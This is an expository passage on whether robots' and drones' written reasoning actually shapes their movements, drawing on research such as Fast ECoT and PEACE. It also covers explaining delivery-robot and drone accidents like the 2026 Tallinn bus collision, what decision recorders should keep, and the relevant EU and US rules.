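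Lin and colleagues draw a different lesson from their result. If the movement depends on the text, a bad text can ruin it, and they found that writing first helped weaker models but could make stronger ones worse. They therefore reversed the order:

π(a, z | o) = π(a | o) × π(z | a, o)

The network chooses the movement from the image, then writes an explanation of it. This version performed better in both driving and arm tasks. Because the network writes the text after choosing the movement, the text cannot have influenced that choice. It may still describe the network's reasons correctly, but it is a post-hoc explanation, and a company that adopts this design should test and label it as one.

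### Cutting the reasoning short

An experimenter can also stop the text partway and make the network move at once. If the movement is already the same as it would have been with the full text, the missing part made no difference. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, turn this into a score for a robot arm:

AFᵢ = |Aᵢ − A|

A is the movement after the full text, Aᵢ is the movement after only the first i parts, and the bars mean adding up the differences in all the numbers that make up the movement. A large value means that the rest of the text still had work to do. For the lunch robot, with the sideways shift as the only number, two robots could write the same text and score very differently:

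| Text so far | Robot A moves left by | AF | Robot B moves left by | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 cm | 2 | 0 cm | 40 |
| "A pram is on the right" | 39 cm | 1 | 15 cm | 25 |
| "There is room on the left. Bear left" | 40 cm | 0 | 40 cm | 0 |

Robot A had practically decided before it wrote anything.

Duan and colleagues found that their arm's score was notably low when it wrote no reasoning, so its movement without text was fairly close to its final one. They suggest that this is because the underlying model first learned to move without writing. The scores were higher when the text was cut off partway, which Duan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the later parts matter. That could be right, but a partial text is also an unfamiliar input, and it may disturb the movement more than no text does. Early answering is therefore better at detecting text that has no effect than at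 proving that text is faithful.

*Fast ECoT* was mainly meant to make the model faster. The original took about 5 seconds for each step, long enough for the lunch robot to travel nearly 9 metres. Much of the text hardly changes from one step to the next, so Duan and colleagues have the model reuse old parts and write several new ones at once. In the fastest version, the arm moves without waiting for the new text, and each step takes about 0.7 seconds. Task success didn't fall, but the score was generally lower in this version, probably because the arm uses older text. A delivery company would face the same choice between speed and a higher score, since a pavement robot can't stand still for 5 seconds every time someone steps in front of it.

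### Picking a movement that matches the plan

The tests so far find mismatches after the robot has moved, but *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to prevent them while the robot is running. The program controlling a simulated arm writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup", then generates ten possible sequences of movement and simulates where each would lead. A vision-language model checks whether the predicted final image matches the plan, and the arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

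This works because the network's movements vary. On familiar tasks with the smallest training set, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow them, such as picking up the cream cheese instead of the soup. With the check, the arm completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. It completed only 45% when the researchers changed the background and camera angle, though that was over 17 percentage points more than the next-best method.

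Here the text affects the movement, because the program rejects sequences that don't fit it. If the lunch robot's plan were "pass the pram on the left", a path to the right would fail the check. But the check doesn't show why the network chose that plan. The network could have written "left" because of the pram or because most paths in its training data went left, and the same movement would pass either way.

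On a pavement, the check would also need a good prediction of what happens next. Wu and colleagues used copies of the simulator, which predicted the arm's surroundings very accurately. A real robot would need a learned model of the street, where a toddler is harder to predict than the objects the arm handled. The vision-language model also received only the first image of the task and the predicted last one, so a path that clipped the pram's wheel and still ended on the left could pass. The check also can't produce a new sequence if none of the ten fits the plan.

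### What researchers have tested on drones

The main experiments on whether robots' written reasons affect their movements used cars and robot arms, mostly in simulation. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a parcel drone or a pavement delivery robot.

*Fly as Instructed* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a drone acts on the reasons it writes. It addresses the problem that a drone may rely on visual shortcuts when the requested motion changes, and it tests its own drone policy with paired changes to the instruction. These tests can show whether the drone responds to a person's instructions, but not whether it responds to its own written reasons, which is what matters when those reasons are offered as an explanation.

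Drones that write reasons do exist. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FreeFly-Thinking*, built one in simulation with two outputs on the same network. One output writes the reasoning and names a manoeuvre, such as "turn left". The other produces the next three waypoints. As with the driving model, another AI model wrote the reasons in the training data to fit flights that were already on record. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether changing the text would change the waypoints, but they did measure how well each output could guide the drone to within 20 metres of its destination:

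| Training | Named manoeuvres | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 27.2% | 11.0% |
| With written reasoning | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| With extra reinforcement learning on the text | 30.4% | 9.6% |

The extra training improved the written reasoning but made the waypoints worse. Each change amounts to only a few of the 192 test flights, so the exact figures don't mean much. Zhou and colleagues expected this result because the extra training was not meant to improve the waypoints. It still matters to anyone who plans to show customers the text, because a single update could make a drone's reasoning more accurate and its flying less accurate.

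### Written plans that a controller carries out

A network can bypass its written reasoning only if it produces the movement itself. If a language model writes only a plan and a conventional program carries it out, the movement comes only from that plan. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes such a design for drones.

A language model receives the request, the drone's state and a list of detected objects with their positions. In a single call, it writes a passage of reasoning followed by an ordered list of commands. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the list is takeoff(5) and forward(3). A conventional program sends the commands to the autopilot one by one and calls the language model again only if a command fails. If the church drone worked this way, its plan could be:

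| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The trees on the right are risky in this wind, so pass the church on the left. |
| Command 1 | Take off to 30 metres |
| Command 2 | Fly to a point left of the church |
| Command 3 | Fly to the customer's garden |

Unlike a VLA's text, the commands are binding. If a command is to go left, the drone either goes left or the log records a failure. An operator can read the list of commands before take-off, and an engineer can compare it with the flight afterwards.

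One exception is a separate safety program that checks every movement command against an altitude range and a boundary around the take-off point. It cancels any command that would cross the boundary and changes an altitude outside the range to the nearest permitted value. If the plan specifies 80 metres and the limit is 50, the drone flies at 50. An explanation of the altitude should therefore come from the safety program, whose rule anyone can look up, rather than from the plan.

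The program that carries out the plan never uses the reasoning, so deleting the sentence about the trees after the model has written the commands would not change the flight. The sentence could have influenced the commands, because the model writes it first. But the model also receives the request and the list of objects, so it can choose commands without relying on the reasoning, just as a VLA can with its movements. For example, the model might have chosen the left because the customer's request mentioned a gate on that side, and mentioned the trees because they sound like a good reason.

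The plan also assumes that the scene will stay roughly the same, so a van that parks in the drop-off spot during the flight does not affect the plan until a command fails. Uysal and colleagues have tested the system only in simulation, on 108 requests, and they describe its behavior without giving success rates. Requests with exact distances produced the most reliable plans, while searches for objects depended on how well the drone could detect them.

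The stated reason is at least easier to test here than in a VLA. An engineer can remove the trees from the stored list of objects, have the model write the plan again several times, and compare the short lists of commands. She doesn't need to edit an image or simulate a flight.

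## Explanations after an accident

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot working for the delivery service Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn and collided with a city bus. The bus driver had braked hard, and several standing passengers fell. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* reports that the city transport company, TLT, put the number of injured at up to nine. TLT also said that the robot had crossed on a red light, which the bus driver and other road users confirmed.

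Starship accepts that the robot misread the signal. According to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, the company blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights.

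This explanation is specific enough to check, but it could describe two different mistakes. Glare from an advertisement could have made the network classify a red light as green. Or, if the signals were lined up, the network could have correctly identified a green light meant for vehicles but matched it to the wrong crossing. Engineers would fix the first mistake with more night-time training images and the second with a better map of which light belongs to which crossing.

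Neither mistake explains why the robot drove in front of a bus. Maria Pashkevich of Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News, in *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, that a robot must make sure a crossing is safe and give way where required. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that the company also said the robot detected no approaching vehicles. If so, the robot also failed to detect the bus, which the advertisement does not explain.

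The robot could also have detected the bus and crossed anyway. A Starship robot did something similar in 2017, when it collided with a car on a Tallinn crossing. Starship's Allan Martinson said in Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus* that the sensor had detected the car, but the robot drove on because it had a green light and therefore the right of way. This is a good explanation because it covers what the robot detected, which rule it applied and what it did as a result. It also lets people object to the rule, for example on the grounds that a pedestrian with a green light would usually still stop for a car that wasn't slowing down.

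### Which records would settle it

Each part of the Tallinn account depends on a different record:

| Claim | Record that would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian light was red | The city's signal log, the bus camera or the robot's own image |
| The robot read it as green | The stored classification, with its confidence |
| It read the wrong light | The position in the image of the light it used |
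| It detected no vehicle | The list of detected objects just before it set off |
| Its rules allowed it to cross | The rule it applied, with the software version |
| Nobody told it to cross | The log of operator commands |
| Staff then moved it to the kerb | Those commands, with the robot's positions and times |

To find out whether the advertisement caused the misreading, an engineer can change the saved image and run the classifier again. Suppose that the robot crosses if the classifier gives green a confidence of at least 0.60. The numbers here are invented, because Starship's figures are not public:

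| Change to the saved image | Green | Red | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.36 | Crosses |
| Cover the vehicle signal | 0.61 | 0.37 | Crosses |
| Darken the advertisement | 0.21 | 0.77 | Waits |

These results indicate that the advertisement changed the decision and the vehicle signal didn't. Photographing the junction at night with the advertisement on and then off would be a better test because it needs no edited image.

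The first row also shows a cause that isn't in the company's list. The classifier's confidence in green was only 0.62, and the robot crossed because the company had set the limit at 0.60. With a limit of 0.90 it would have waited, though it would also have waited at many real green lights. "The advertisement confused the robot" would be true in this example, but it would leave out the company's choice of limit. If the confidence had been 0.99, raising the limit to 0.90 would not have helped. An investigator can tell the two cases apart only if the robot stored the confidence as well as the word "green".

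According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026), Aaviksoo also said that Starship's robots had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times. He offered the number as evidence that such accidents are rare, but the earlier crossings could also help explain this one. If the robots crossed there on hundreds of dark evenings with the same advertisement lit, darkness and the advertisement can't be the whole explanation, and Starship has to find out what was different on 26 October. For example, the advertisement might have been showing a green picture.

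### Did the robot leave?

TLT board member Andrei Novikov told ERR News that the robot "fled, if you can put it that way". Aaviksoo disputes this, saying the robot contacted Starship's back-office team, whose job was to get it off the road, and then waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. He said the situation had seemed clear to the company because the bus had left and no police or rescue vehicles were at the scene.

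The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. TLT says the robot left before the police arrived, which could be true even if it waited for ten minutes before driving off. TLT's bus had also driven on. The driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, nobody said they did, and he and the control centre decided to continue the route. The accounts do disagree about whether the robot pulled over to the kerb immediately after the collision or carried on. Wilkins writes that it reportedly continued on its delivery route.

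The order of events also matters. In ERR News' version, the robot contacted the team before it moved to the kerb, but in Kaper's version it did so after the ten minutes. If the team took over straight away, a person chose where the robot went, and the complaint that "the robot fled" is about Starship's staff. If they took over later, the software chose, and an engineer should look for the rule that made the robot drive away from a collision.

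Starship's evidence is its telemetry, the data that the robot sends back as it drives. According to The Machine Record, the company says this data shows the robot moving to a safe spot and staying there for several minutes. The telemetry may well be accurate, but the company holds it. The collision itself was also recorded independently. Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes footage from outside the bus, which shows the robot crossing without stopping, and from inside, which shows passengers falling or coming out of their seats. The bus cameras are less useful for the ten minutes at the kerb because the bus drove away.

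An earlier accident shows why outside footage is useful. In April 2020, a delivery robot in Tallinn drove into the wheel of a turning bus. In Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?*, the bus driver said that a representative of the robot company came to the scene, insisted that such a thing couldn't happen, then watched the camera footage and admitted that the robot had driven into the bus. This is only the driver's account, but the representative's first reaction is understandable, because if a robot's software fails to detect a bus, its log of detected objects won't contain one.

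Starship promised to share the results of its inquiry with the police and the public. In late November, The Machine Record still listed no regulator or court documents. The company had changed its delivery routes to avoid the junction, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026). A nearby customer who asks why her lunch now takes a longer route should therefore be told that the company closed the junction to its robots after an accident.

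### Software or a remote driver

In March 2026, delivery robots collided with bus shelters in Chicago. An explanation of a collision like that must first establish whether the software or a remote driver was steering. If the software was in control, "the robot failed to detect the glass" is a reasonable guess. If a remote driver was steering, the detector's output may not have affected the robot's movement, and the investigator needs to know what the driver could see on her screen and how old the picture was. At 4 mph, a half-second delay puts the robot 0.9 metres ahead of where the picture shows it.

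A person and the software can also share control. The person might only approve a crossing while the software steers, or the software might brake while the person steers. A log entry that reads "remote assistance: yes" doesn't distinguish between these cases. The log should record who controlled the steering, the speed and the permission to proceed, and when control of each changed.

An explanation of an accident can decide who is responsible. In July 2026, a remotely driven taxi collided with another car in Tallinn. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the operator, about 15 km away, had stopped at a red light and then gone through the junction. Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle. The taxi company said the vehicle's systems had worked normally. If so, only the operator can explain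 why they drove on, although the log can show when they pressed the pedal.

A robot that doesn't move can need an explanation too. In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot stayed at the site of a police operation in Chandler, Arizona. To say that it stopped and waited safely describes its behaviour and leaves out the cause. There are several possible causes, and they call for different responses:

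| Possible cause | Evidence in the log | What the company should change |
|---|---|---|
| People or vehicles blocked the way | Obstacles on every path it considered | How it asks for help |
| It lost its connection | A gap in messages to the operator | What it does when it is cut off |
| An operator told it to wait | A stop command | The operator's instructions |
| It had no rule for the situation | A default stop with no obstacle | The software's rules |

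"Safely" is also a judgement, not something the robot records. A stationary robot is usually safe on an empty pavement, but it could block an officer who needs to get past, so the company would have to show what the robot or its operator knew about the scene.

### A drone that registered a landing in mid-air

Aviation has official investigators who can obtain a company's data. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other during test flights in Oregon. Documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation trace the crashes to the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A software update had made the lidar readings more vulnerable to rain. In light rain, the lidar gave false readings that caused the software to register a landing and switch off the drones' motors in midair.

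Like the report from a robot that brakes for a poster, the explanation "I stopped the motors because I had landed" would have been faithful to the drone's decision but wrong, because the drone had not landed. An investigator could find the error by comparing the landing signal with the altitude, so the recorder has to keep readings that the decision didn't use. Two crashes so close together also suggested a shared cause, such as the weather or the software version, rather than a broken part in one drone.

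### What a decision recorder has to keep

A recorder that stores only the robot's position and speed can show that it entered the crossing, but not why. To reconstruct the decision, an engineer needs the inputs the software used, what it concluded from them, the options it compared, the command it sent and how the wheels responded. The engineer also needs the exact versions of the map, settings and neural networks that the robot was using. If the company updates the network that recognizes traffic lights the week after an accident and deletes the old one, running the saved image again will show only how the new network interprets it.

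Storage limits how much a robot can record. If a robot has twelve cameras and each takes five one-megabyte pictures a second, the pictures would fill 216 gigabytes an hour. A two-kilobyte text record of each decision, made five times a second, would fill 36 megabytes an hour. A company can therefore keep the text from every trip and have the robot overwrite old pictures with new ones unless it receives a signal to save them.

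The recording loop has to be long enough to include the decision. A robot travelling at 4 mph takes almost seven seconds to cross a 12-metre road, so if a bus hits it on the far side, a five-second loop would show the collision but not the traffic light the robot detected from the kerb. Thirty seconds would be safer, and a minute would often show whether the robot had waited for the light to change.

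The robot also needs a trigger for saving its recordings, and an impact alone is not enough. In Tallinn, passengers fell because the bus braked sharply, and they could have fallen even if it had stopped a metre short of the robot. The robot would then have detected no impact and might have overwritten the pictures. The company can add triggers for a vehicle that brakes nearby, a crossing on a low-confidence signal, or a takeover by an operator. It also needs a way for people outside the company to report an incident before the recording is overwritten.

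Clock errors are easy to overlook. If the robot's clock is two seconds behind the city's signal log and the robot sets off just after the light turns red, it will appear to have set off on green. The recorder should regularly store the difference between its own clock and a common reference, such as satellite time.

Even a very good recorder leaves gaps. It can't show a bus that was outside every camera's view, or a possible match that the detector discarded before the log was written. The operator's commands don't include her reasons, so somebody has to ask her soon afterwards, and her memory may be wrong. A learned policy may have no readable rule to recover. A rerun can also differ slightly from the original if the program's timing affected the result. And if a rerun with the advertisement dark shows that the robot would have waited, it still doesn't show what the bus driver would have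 done next.

### What the rules require

Accident rules mostly require companies to stop, report and keep records. Pashkevich told ERR News that after a traffic accident in Estonia, a delivery robot's operator or user must make sure that the robot stops and poses no further danger. If someone has been injured or killed and the operator can recognise this, for instance through a camera, the operator or user must notify the emergency centre and follow its instructions. This duty is weak when the injured people are inside a bus, where the robot's cameras may not show them. She listed no duty to explain the robot's decision.

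The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closer. It requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. It also requires a log of the versions of safety software installed after the machine was sold, kept for five years after each installation. Both would help to reconstruct a decision like the one in Tallinn. But the records are only for showing a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. The regulation gives an injured passenger no right to see them. A robot with a hand-written planner and no learned safety functions may fall outside the one-year rule, and the regulation doesn't cover aircraft, including drones.

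The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. It also gives people a right to an explanation when they are significantly affected by a decision based on certain listed kinds of system, such as those used to select job applicants or assess credit. Systems that choose a delivery robot's path are not on the list, so a recipient or bystander can't use the Act to demand the reason for a detour.

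US drone rules focus on reporting accidents. Under Part 107, the federal rules for small drones, the pilot must report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. Many delivery services fly under air-carrier certificates, which impose further duties. If an accident is serious enough that the NTSB must be notified, the operator must also preserve the wreckage and records, including any recordings of the flight. Investigators then determine the cause. None of these rules requires the company to tell someone whose roof was hit why the drone was flying there.

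IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, deals with explanation most directly. It sets out levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for different groups of people, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A company could use it to specify what its robots must record and what they must be able to explain to each group. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

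Insurance claims can lead to an explanation even where the law doesn't require one. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News that passengers who fall on a braking bus can claim from the bus's insurer, whoever caused the accident. The insurer then determines who was at fault, and if it was the robot or its operator, it can try to recover the payment from the robot's owner. This gives the insurer a reason to ask for the image, the confidence and the rule, but the passenger can be paid in full without learning why the robot crossed.
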